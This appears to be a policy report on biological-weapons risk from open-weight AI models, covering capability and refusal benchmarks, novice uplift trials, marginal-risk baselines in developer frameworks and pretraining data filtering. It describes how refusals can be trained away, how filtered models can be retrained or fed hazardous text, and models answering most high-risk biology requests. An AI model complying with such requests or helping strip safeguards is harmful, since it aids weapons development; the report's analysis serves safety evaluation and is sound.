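| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 107 | Practical virology | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Laboratory work with pathogens that could serve as weapons | 31% | Beam, 61% | 61% |

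On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the most relevant of the four, all thirteen models scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with an expert reference score of 31%. Expert biologists answered only questions from their own fields, and their median score was below 31%, according to SecureBio, the non-profit that also reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss study. They would presumably do worse on questions outside their fields, so the 31% figure probably overstates how well they would do on the whole test.

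Lucky guesses do not explain the scores. On three of the tests, each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. The virology test lists between four and ten. Guessing would succeed about one time in fifteen with four statements, and less than one time in a thousand with ten. This strict marking also helps explain the low expert scores. A virologist who is wrong about one of ten statements gets no credit for the question, although she could look it up in her laboratory.

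Beam's first place is close to a tie, because the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points (√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049), so differences that small mean little. Reflection had an interest in presenting Beam as an ordinary open model, but it gained nothing by reporting that Beam came first on a test of dangerous knowledge, which makes that result a little more credible.

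Even the lowest-scoring of the thirteen models reached 48.3%, well above the expert reference on this test. The thirteen include gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, and Muse Glimmer, which Meta made small enough to run on a laptop. So for more than a year anyone has been able to download a model that scores well above the expert reference, and running one no longer requires expensive hardware.

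### What question tests leave out

These four tests, like OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, do not show whether a model could guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. The virology results also exclude 172 of the full test's 279 questions because they require images, although much laboratory troubleshooting starts with visual inspection.

Reflection went somewhat beyond questions and answers by giving the models two kinds of multi-step computer task involving DNA sequences, with ten examples of each. On the easier kind, eleven of the thirteen models solved every example at least once in three attempts. On the harder kind, even the best model earned less than half the available marks on average. Nobody made any physical DNA, and ten examples are too few to show how the models would do on other sequences.

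Scores can also overstate a model's knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that models score higher on questions that resemble their training data. This is probably a minor problem here, because Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open model for programming, lists three of the four tests as private. Developers are less likely to have trained on questions that aren't on the web.

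For open models, there is a stronger reason to think the scores are too low. Reflection tested the models as released, but an attacker could train a copy further in biology. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore proposes counting an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability on release than a closed one. How much lower depends on what the extra training adds. For gpt-oss, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. This suggests that a modest adjustment is enough for knowledge tests, though the evidence comes from one model.

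Outsiders cannot say with any confidence whether these scores would put a model above OpenAI's High threshold or Anthropic's CB-1, because OpenAI has not published all the scores it uses and both companies also rely on judgement. The open models' results are consistent with being above those thresholds but do not prove it.

### How often open models refuse

Open models differ far more in which requests they refuse than in their knowledge of biology. Reflection ran *BioTIER* (2026), the refusal test that Meta gives as an example in its safety framework. The run used 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer.

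| Model | High-risk requests refused |
|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 77.1% |
| Beam | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% |
| The ten other models | 35.9% or lower |

The ten models that refused least often each responded to at least 255 of the 398 high-risk requests. Some of those responses may have been useless, because Reflection counted any substantive attempt as a response even if it was wrong. No model reached the 80% refusal rate that Meta gives as an example of an acceptable result for a model above its moderate risk level. Every model, including the three more cautious ones, answered at least 97.2% of the harmless requests, so developers with much lower refusal rates can't easily argue that they had to choose between safety and usefulness to biologists.

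Two outside evaluations of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, found the same weakness. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested the model on dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, though SaferAI judged it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cybersecurity.

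The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a less extreme result with different questions. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. Part of the gap with the American models exists because CAISI tested them with their developers' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, as an attacker could.

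A legitimate scientist would want help with many dual-use tasks, so a zero refusal rate on them is less alarming than it sounds. People can also train the refusals away, so the rates mainly indicate how much effort a person needs to get an answer. With most of these models, someone with no technical skill could often get one just by asking.

### Few independent tests of dangerous knowledge

None of three published government assessments of leading Chinese open models measured how much the model knows about making biological weapons. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident, detailed mistake would count as much as good advice. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*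 (2026) covers only cyberattacks. An earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included general science questions but no test of biological misuse.

The two institutes may have biological results that they consider too sensitive to publish. That would be understandable, but it leaves the public dependent on what developers report about their own models, and most developers of open models do too little testing to report much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, sets out four evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open weights. It also reviews 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Developers had followed all four practices for only one family, and for most families they had followed none.

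Reflection's comparison is valuable partly because of this shortage. It used the same tests, marking and answer-length limits for all thirteen models, and it supplied scores that some of the other developers might never have published. An outside body could repeat the comparison each time a strong open model appears, and it wouldn't need the developers' permission because anyone can download the models.

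### What happened when novices used models

Only a trial with people can show whether a model's knowledge helps them do more. Hong and colleagues published the most informative such trial in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without AI models from mid-2025, and found no significant difference between the groups on the main outcome.

This is good evidence that models of that period could not turn an ordinary beginner into a competent laboratory worker, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. Suppose, using invented figures, that the trial had two equal groups and that 10% of novices would succeed without AI and 20% with it. The models would then have doubled the success rate, yet a trial of this size would fail to find a significant difference more than half the time. A finding of no significant difference therefore does not rule out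 a real benefit, particularly for tasks at which most beginners fail.

The trial may be a fairly good guide to open models, although it is already out of date for closed ones. Open models reached the general level of mid-2025 closed models between late 2025 and spring 2026. If the closed models gave novices little help in the laboratory, open models of similar ability probably did too. This inference is weaker for the stronger open models released later in 2026.

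There is little newer evidence from human trials. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 in a trial with twenty novices, who wrote plans but did no laboratory work. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Until someone publishes laboratory results for models from 2026, it is reasonable to treat the Hong trial as the best available estimate and to expect that the effect has grown since.

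Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on the importance of tacit knowledge, which creates a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

The example shows that a determined attacker can sometimes master difficult practical work. It doesn't show how often such people succeed, because those who tried and gave up are mostly unknown. Chemistry is also an imperfect comparison, since making a biological agent usually requires keeping something alive. But Brent and McKelvey identify a real limit of trials with ordinary volunteers, which measure how typical participants do over a fixed period, while the danger may come from one unusually persistent person who can spend a year on the work. Their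 argument and Hong and colleagues' result could both be correct.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models follow closed ones at a fairly steady distance, the dates on which companies first applied biological safeguards give a rough idea of when open models reached the same level. Estimates of the distance vary:

- Epoch AI, a research organisation whose estimate *BioTIER* cites, put the general lag at about four months in 2026.
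- When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.
- CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from June, had similar overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, from the previous December. That is a lag of about six months.
- On cyberattacks, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, depending on the tasks.

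The results depend partly on who chooses the tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. It was eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks, some of which are private. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, so the eight-month figure deserves more weight.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter biological protections in May 2025, and in July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biological capability. If open models lag by four months, they would have matched Claude Opus 4's general ability by September 2025 and ChatGPT Agent's by November. If they lag by eight months, the dates would be January and March 2026. Even on the slower estimate, people have been able to download models of that general level since spring 2026. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 supports this without relying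 on an average lag, because GPT-5 came out after both closed models.

The dates suggest that several open developers have published models at about the level where Anthropic and OpenAI thought it prudent to take special care. This doesn't establish that open models crossed a biological threshold in the spring, since Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 only as a precaution.

Published models may lag closed ones by less in biology than they do in general. On a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 (72%), a closed model only about two months older, and behind GPT-5.5 (79%). The gaps were wider on a private software test, where V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 could help state weapons programmes. However, the science questions cover physics and chemistry as well as biology,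 and they measure knowledge better than the ability to carry out a long project.

The lag could also be longer, for two reasons. Helping a novice over several weeks is more like a long software project than a science quiz, and V4 Pro did much worse on the software test than on the science questions. An open developer can also remove hazardous biology from its training data, and its model might then stay years behind a closed one in that area while matching it in everything else. UK AISI has published lag figures for cyberattacks, but nobody has published one for biological misuse, so a range of perhaps two to eight months is about as precise as the evidence allows.

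The gap between the best open and closed models may be the wrong measure of how much help an attacker can get, because a closed model that knows more but refuses to answer is less useful to them than an open one that knows a little less and complies. Henry Papadatos, SaferAI's director, made this point about GLM-5.2 when he said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". On that view, an open release can give the public its first unrestricted use of an ability that closed models have had for months.

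### The evidence on novel agents

Nearly all of these results concern known agents. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with existing pathogens, and its questions have established answers. Even developers whose frameworks mention novel agents often don't test whether their models could help create them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes tests for the first two catastrophic outcomes in Meta's 2025 framework but none for the third, which concerns novel weapons. Meta found that its programming model did no better in biology than similar open models, including gpt-oss-120b, and concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add to the risk of the two outcomes it had tested for.

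World-Class Biology comes closest to measuring the help an expert might want. It tests whether models can interpret experimental findings and combine ideas from different branches of biology. Kimi K3 answered 47.9% of the questions correctly, while biologists with doctorates averaged below 14%. A model that interprets other people's results this well could plausibly save a specialist some time. But the question writers already knew the answers, and a person designing a novel agent would need the model to be right about something nobody has tried.

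General models might also contribute by operating specialised biological software, such as programs that design proteins. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software. According to RAND, which published the study, the tests covered choosing suitable tools, both for isolated questions and for specific design scenarios, and the first steps of using them. The agents could manage these first steps, which might lower the expertise a person needs to use such tools at all.

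Lee and colleagues did not establish that the agents could design anything dangerous, and they recommend testing design ability directly. Choosing and starting a program is a small part of the work, and a beginner who did both still could not tell whether the design was any good. The result is more worrying when the user has some biological training but lacks computing skills. If the best of the seven agents ran on closed models, the lags above suggest that open models will probably have caught up by early 2027.

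How often a model refuses requests is an even poorer guide to the risk from novel agents than from known ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a test called SPIKE-Bench, in which language models' refusal rates poorly predicted how risky the protein sequences they generated were. A request for a sequence may look like ordinary research, and the person or filter reading the answer can't easily tell what the sequence would do.

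No laboratory trial appears to have measured how much AI models help experts, although experts are the people most likely to try to create a novel agent. Researchers could run such a trial without involving anything hazardous. They could ask experienced biologists to design a harmless protein with an unusual property, give half of them an open model, and make the designs to see which ones worked. The result would be indirect evidence about weapons, but considerably better evidence than another set of exam questions would provide.

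## Judging a release against models already available

A developer with a capable new model can often point to a rival's model that people have already downloaded. If the rival's model is just as good at biology, publishing another may make little difference to an attacker. This argument rests on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with other models and sources:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

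Most developers use some form of comparison between a new release and the models already available, and it can decide whether a promise to withhold weights ever takes effect. The result depends on the baseline the developer chooses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a biological attack was 1% before language models existed, that today's open models have raised it to 2%, and that a new release would raise it to 2.1%. The release adds a tenth of a percentage point if the baseline includes today's open models, but if the baseline is a world without language models, the new model and its predecessors together more than double the risk. A developer could truthfully report either result.

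### Which baseline each developer uses

According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an overview by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thresholds in published frameworks typically depend on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise "compared to other available resources". Those resources could be textbooks and search engines, or could include every AI model on the internet. If they include AI models, the threshold rises whenever someone publishes a better one.

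OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic avoid this in their definitions by comparing a model with a fixed point in the past or with a world without generative AI. Two American developers of open models instead compare a new model with those already available. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says the company judged its Inkling models mainly by whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Reflection used a similar test for Beam.

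| Developer | What it compares a model with | Does the baseline move when others release models? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | A world without generative AI | No |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with no AI, or with the best models of 2023 | No |
| Meta (2026), choice of outcomes | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | No |
| Meta (2026), uplift studies | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models | Yes |
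| Thinking Machines | Existing open-weight models | Yes |
| Reflection | Comparable open-weight models | Yes |

Meta appears twice because it uses different baselines at different stages. When it decides which catastrophic outcomes belong in its 2026 framework, it ignores what people can do with general-purpose AI. But it defines an uplift study as an experiment that compares people who have the model with a control group that may use existing AI models. If those models already helped the control group as much, the study would find no uplift, and the new model could look harmless even though the outcome stayed on Meta's list.

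Meta did make the scope of its framework less dependent on competitors. Under the 2025 version, a model could drop out of scope as others improved. The 2026 version also covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and any model that is probably at least as advanced as one Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards. Meta must therefore assess such models whatever competitors do, but the assessment may still use a baseline that moves as other models improve.

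### What happens when a competitor goes first

In its 2025 framework, Meta reserved its strictest response for models that would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario. The Center for AI Policy asked what "uniquely" meant if another model, or a small group of human experts, could enable the same attack. Taken literally, the word would exempt two equally dangerous models from that response, because neither would be unique.

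Meta's main standard is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which it defines as being a material factor in the outcome. The older test was whether the model would uniquely enable the scenario, which Meta defines as being "an essential controlling factor". Two models can both be material factors, so the new standard makes it harder for Meta to cite a competitor's model as an excuse for a release. Meta still uses the older test for one of the two ways a model can reach the critical level.

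OpenAI keeps its definition of danger fixed but lets its response change. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a High model before deploying it, but its framework makes an exception if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, provided that it:

- confirms that the other release has happened;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
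- announces the change publicly;
- keeps its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The last condition is the most useful. If a competitor published the weights of a dangerous model, OpenAI could relax the limits on its own service, but it could not publish an equally dangerous model with equally weak protection. However, if the competitor's model had no protection beyond refusals, almost any closed service would be better protected, so the condition would be easy to meet. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the overall risk would increase, again by comparison with what is already available.

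Anthropic's May 2025 policy contained a similar exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would add little to the total risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. In its current policy, Anthropic separates its commitments from recommendations it does not promise to follow on its own, which gives it similar freedom without a special exception. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some protections achieve little unless other developers adopt them too, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

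A related exception covers theft. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template METR prepared for a hypothetical developer, drops the duty to guard a model's unreleased weights if the model is less capable than an open-weight model on the market. This is sensible because a thief would gain little. But a model can be less capable overall and still better at biology, so a developer applying such a rule would need to compare biological ability separately.

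These exceptions can greatly weaken a promise about dangerous models without anyone breaking it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can publish a model freely and after minimal evaluation, even if another company considers it too dangerous to release openly. Under a marginal-risk rule, the first company's release may then give the second a reason to publish as well.

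### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

Thinking Machines says that finding a model does not extend dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use. A model that accepts images, or that people can customise cheaply, might help an attacker more than one with the same test scores but neither feature.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests and had four outside organisations examine its two Inkling models before release. One of them, FAR.AI, checked whether the models gave help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks. Thinking Machines then trained copies of both models to comply with harmful requests. The copies' capabilities in the dangerous fields remained comparable to those of existing open models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely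 to add material risk, and noted that defenders already faced models at or above Inkling's level.

This is a fairly careful use of marginal risk. The company tested altered copies, considered ease of use as well as ability, and accepted that its approach would have to change as its models approached the frontier. It did not specify what evidence should justify or prevent a move to a more open form of release, though it plans to publish a more detailed framework. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how large an increase in risk it would consider material.

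A released model can also become part of the baseline for judging the next one, as Inkling did. Thinking Machines published Inkling partly because similar models were already available. Reflection then assessed Beam against twelve models, including Inkling. Now that Beam is available, the next developer can compare its own model with Beam.

### Reflection's "Limited" rating

Reflection assessed Beam under its Open Safety Framework, which covers biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. It gave the model the lowest rating, Limited, in all four categories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines this rating as meaning that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and does not materially expand the threats people face "relative to comparable open-weight models".

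Under this definition, a model rated Limited could still give a great deal of help. If Kimi K3 could guide a beginner all the way to a weapon, a new model with the same ability could still be rated Limited, because the danger would already exist. The report gives no figure for a material difference, so Reflection could accept a somewhat more capable model without clearly breaking its rule. The framework also allows Reflection to withhold a model with severe and irreversible risks, but the company would presumably have no reason to do so for a model it had rated Limited.

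For biology, Reflection relied on knowledge tests, computer tasks, refusal rates, a trial with novices and an outside evaluation. Beam generally scored within the range of the other open models, so it is reasonable to conclude that it was not far ahead of them. Reflection then weighed this result alongside other barriers to an attack and the "wide existing availability of comparable capability". But the comparison with other open models had already accounted for that availability, so counting it again as a separate reassurance gives it too much weight.

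Reflection AI's plans will make the same rating harder to justify next time. In *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* (2025), the company promised to assess risks before release, but also set out to build open models so capable that developers everywhere would choose them. If it succeeds, its models will eventually be more capable than the ones it uses as a baseline. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that Beam's scores were still rising when its four weeks of reinforcement learning (training on graded attempts at tasks) ended, so a stronger successor seems likely.

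Reflection also announced the release before finishing the assessment. On 6 October, Help Net Security reported that Beam was still in final safety testing and that the company planned to publish the weights later that month. The company said it would publish the safety results with the weights, so outsiders had no more chance to influence the decision than they had with Muse Spark Open.

### Twenty novices and two models

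Reflection's trial is the only part of its biological assessment that measured people using the model. An outside company recruited participants with no university-level science background and at most an undergraduate education. Twenty completed the study, ten using a version of Beam from shortly before its launch and ten using Kimi K3. Reflection gave the models aliases so that participants would not know which one they were using.

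Each participant had five hours to write a laboratory plan concerning a known virus, using only the assigned model. The participants did no laboratory work. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how many successive stages the plan completed successfully.

| Result | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
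| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One participant accounts for most of the difference between the means. That person used Kimi K3 and scored 56, about 85% of the group's combined score of 66. The other nine Kimi K3 users averaged about 1.1, much closer to Beam's 0.4.

Only three of the twenty participants scored anything, two with Kimi K3 and one with Beam, which is the most even split possible. If all three had used Kimi K3, the evidence of a difference would still have been weak, because chance alone would put all three in the same group about 21% of the time. The trial therefore gives almost no information about which model is more helpful, and Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant.

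It calls the result evidence of a "slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam, but concludes only that neither model offers material biological uplift to novices. Even that conclusion is too strong, because no group in the trial worked without a model. The person who scored 56 might have scored zero with a search engine, in which case Kimi K3 helped them a great deal, or they might have been unusually able and done well anyway. The trial cannot show which is true, and this matters a lot if the concern is the occasional novice who succeeds.

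Ten people are also too few to rule out rare successes. If a quarter of such novices could write a good plan with Beam, a group of ten would still include no successful participant about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). If only one in ten could, this would happen about 35% of the time. Even when most people in a study fail, the true success rate could be high enough to be very worrying once thousands of people had the model.

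Beam's refusals may also have affected the comparison. In Reflection's separate test, Beam refused high-risk biological requests much more often than Kimi K3. If participants scored low because Beam declined to help, the result is weak evidence of how much a copy would help once someone had removed its refusals. Thinking Machines avoided this problem in its automated tests by using copies trained to comply, though it did not report a trial with people.

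The trial supports the modest conclusion that most people without scientific training could not produce a useful plan in five hours with either model. This fits the earlier finding that novices with AI models did not do significantly better in a laboratory. The trial offers no evidence about trained scientists or about someone who works on the problem for months. It also did not test novel agents, because Reflection chose a virus that scientists had already described so that participants would not need to do original research.

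A better trial would have one group with no AI, one with Kimi K3 and one with a copy of Beam that did not refuse requests. It would also have to be much larger, with about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one. That would be expensive for one company, but several developers could share the cost and the control groups.

### How small increases accumulate

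Wallace and colleagues, who tested gpt-oss before OpenAI released it, warned that a series of releases could gradually bring open models to a dangerous level. Suppose, for example, that developers agree not to publish any model more than 5% better in biology than the best open model, and that each new release uses the full allowance. If the first model has an ability of 100, the second will have an ability of 105 and the third about 110.

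| Release | Ability | Increase over the previous best | Increase over the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 105.0 | 5% | 5% |
| Second | 110.3 | 5% | 10% |
| Fourth | 121.6 | 5% | 22% |
| Eighth | 147.7 | 5% | 48% |

After eight releases, each 5% better than the last, the best open model is 48% better than the original (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48), although every developer has kept the rule. If they had measured against the original model instead, with the same 5% allowance, the second release would have broken the rule.

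Real tests are not precise enough to enforce a 5% limit. On a test of 100 questions, a 5% improvement would raise a score of 60% to 63%, a rise smaller than the standard error. An honest developer could measure carefully and still not know whether its model was better than the last one. Each developer could conclude that it had found no material difference, and the combined increase would become obvious only after several releases.

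Eight releases might not take long. Meta, Reflection, Moonshot and Amazon all published large models between mid-October and the start of December 2026. Not all of these models set a new record, so the example probably exaggerates the pace. But it may also be too optimistic, because a developer that has promised nothing can publish a model 30% better than its predecessors in a single step. Every developer that compares itself with the best open model may then publish one as good, so the least cautious developer able to build a leading model can set the standard for the others.

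A baseline model may also have reached the public without a proper biological assessment. The published British and American government assessment of Kimi K3 covers only cyberattacks. If Reflection showed that Beam resembled Kimi K3 in biology, that would not establish that either model was safe to publish.

### Why marginal risk still matters

The argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that if an attacker can already download Kimi K3, keeping a weaker model private protects almost nobody. The attacker uses Kimi K3 instead, while researchers and companies lose a model they could have used. In the opening example, withholding the new model would reduce the yearly risk from 2.1% to 2%. Its developer might reasonably decide that the benefits of release outweigh the extra 0.1 percentage points of risk, particularly if the new model refuses dangerous requests more often than its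 competitors and draws users away from them.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* argues for this approach more broadly. It sets out a six-part method for assessing a release, which includes identifying the threat, examining existing defences, estimating the marginal risk and stating how uncertain the estimate is. The paper applies the method to seven kinds of misuse, including biological misuse, and finds that earlier studies rarely assessed marginal risk rigorously. It argues that policymakers should demand evidence of added risk before assuming that closed models are safer.

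That is a good reply to anyone who blames publication for every dangerous answer an open model gives. But the shortage of rigorous studies is a problem for developers too, because they cannot show that a release adds nothing if nobody has measured how much it adds. Who wins the argument then depends on who has to provide the evidence, and Özcan and colleagues think developers should. They argue that a company should open a model only if it has credible evidence that it can mitigate the risks, and that precedent is not a sufficient reason to open one.

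Open models can also strengthen defences, which would lower the marginal risk or even make it negative. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, believes a system that stops one attack can help to fend off millions more. SaferAI's Papadatos considers this overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than the institutions they attack, since a criminal group can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot. They disagree about cybersecurity, but Delangue's argument is probably weaker in biology because defences such as vaccines are slow to develop, as Amodei pointed out.

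The defence also depends on a second model of equal ability being useless to an attacker who has the first. This is mostly true, but the second model may run on cheaper equipment, accept photographs or refuse less often. An attacker can also ask both models the same question and treat disagreement as a warning, which helps someone who cannot recognise a mistake. A developer that compares only test scores would miss these effects.

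The more serious omission is the effect on other developers. If Beam's release makes it easier for the next company to justify releasing a slightly stronger model, that later release is partly a consequence of Beam's, and a full estimate of marginal risk would include it. Developers usually estimate this risk as if their competitors' decisions were independent of their own, although several have written policies that make their decisions depend on their competitors'.

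### Fixed baselines, ceilings and running totals

A fixed baseline prevents the gradual increase because every model is measured against the same date, which is 2021 for OpenAI's ratings. But eventually every capable model will far exceed what people could do in 2021, and the rating will no longer help a company choose between them. OpenAI deals with this by keeping the rating fixed and letting the safeguards change, but competitors' models then affect its decision again.

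An absolute ceiling is a level of ability above which a developer will not publish weights, whatever others have done. Wallace and colleagues recommended considering absolute risk along with the comparison to available models, and Meta's 2025 rule against releasing high-risk models came close to a ceiling. Such a rule is easy to understand and leaves less room for argument about which models are comparable. But once a competitor has released a model above the ceiling, a developer that keeps to the rule gives up the benefits of release while giving the public little protection. A ceiling therefore works best if developers adopt it before anyone has reached it.

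Cumulative accounting would keep a running total of what open releases have added since an agreed date. If the total allowance in the earlier example were 20%, the first three releases could go ahead (1.05³ ≈ 1.16) but the fourth could not (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22). For a single test score, this is the same as a fixed baseline with a larger allowance, but the total could also include changes that scores miss, such as a model that runs on a laptop or costs a tenth as much to use. An outside body should probably keep the total, since each developer has an interest in understating its own contribution. Reflection's tests of thirteen models show that measuring these additions is practical, at least for knowledge.

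Thinking Machines proposes releasing a model in stages. The developer would first offer it as a service to a limited group, then open the service to everyone under monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines also offers a service through which customers can train a model further while the company keeps the weights. This would let a developer see how people use and alter a model before publishing the weights, which cannot be undone. The developer would have better evidence, but would still have to choose a baseline and decide how much additional risk to accept.

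For novel agents, developers could still agree on a limit on what the models they release can do, without giving up much. No developer appears to have reported an open model that can substitute for the specialists such work requires, so the first company to build one could not truthfully claim that an equivalent was already available. But the company could miss the difference if it tested only knowledge of existing pathogens. Its model might score about the same as competitors' models and receive the lowest rating, even though it could do something no published model had done.

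## Publishing weights with the dangerous knowledge left out

A developer can keep a promise to withhold dangerous models and still publish weights if the published model never learned the dangerous material. Developers usually do this through data filtering, which means leaving hazardous text out of the training data. In experiments, filtering has withstood far more retraining than refusals and other safeguards added to a finished model. But someone with the right documents could still undo it with little compute, and the published experiments used models much smaller than the leading open ones. Filtering is also the usual safeguard for specialised models of proteins and genomes, where reversing it has taken little compute.

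### How filtering works

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. A developer that wants a model without certain knowledge has to act before this stage:

1. It decides what counts as hazardous, and therefore which legitimate uses of the knowledge it is willing to give up.
2. It sorts the documents. A collection may contain hundreds of millions, so a cheap search for suspicious terms can come first, and a classifier then examines only the documents that the search flags.
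3. It removes the hazardous documents, and may add harmless ones to keep the amount of training the same.
4. It trains the model from the beginning on what remains.
5. It tests the model's general ability, to find out what the filter cost, and its knowledge of the removed subject, to find out whether the filter worked.

The fourth step makes filtering a poor emergency measure. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to pay for a new training run to apply a filter. To avoid that expense, it has to choose its filter before it knows how capable the model would have been without one.

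Sorting mistakes matter because models can learn from fragments of text. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English documents with only scattered French phrases. In their experiments, even a small rise in the share of wrongly labelled text made filtering significantly less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but its model then loses more useful knowledge.

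### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) reported a test of filtering aimed at biological weapons. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on an ordinary collection of text and the others on filtered versions of it.

The team drew up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents related to hazardous biology, and passed any document with at least two of those terms to a classifier. More than 90% of documents didn't need to go to the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection.

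O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test that the Apertus team also ran. Choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, when guessing would score 25%, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which a model could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

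The team then trained the filtered models further on text about hazardous biology, as an attacker might. The models still resisted relearning after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. The effect of filtering also survived retraining on harmless text, which any business might do to adapt a model to its work. The same retraining quickly undid a safeguard the team had added after pretraining.

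O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. The models were originally trained on 550 billion, about 1,800 times as many as the simulated attack used. Anyone able to run a hundred steps of retraining could almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable documents could reverse the filter for less than $100 in computing time.

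Getting those documents may be the real obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP questions and texts, which are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Novices would have the most trouble, because they would not know what to collect. An experienced virologist may already have much of the relevant literature on her own computer. Filtering therefore seems to protect better against novices making known agents than against experts making novel ones.

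The team also taught the filtered models false biology, hoping to make it harder for an attacker to teach them the truth. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents drew the models' attention to biology in a way that helped them guess.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues asked models 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when the summary was included. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

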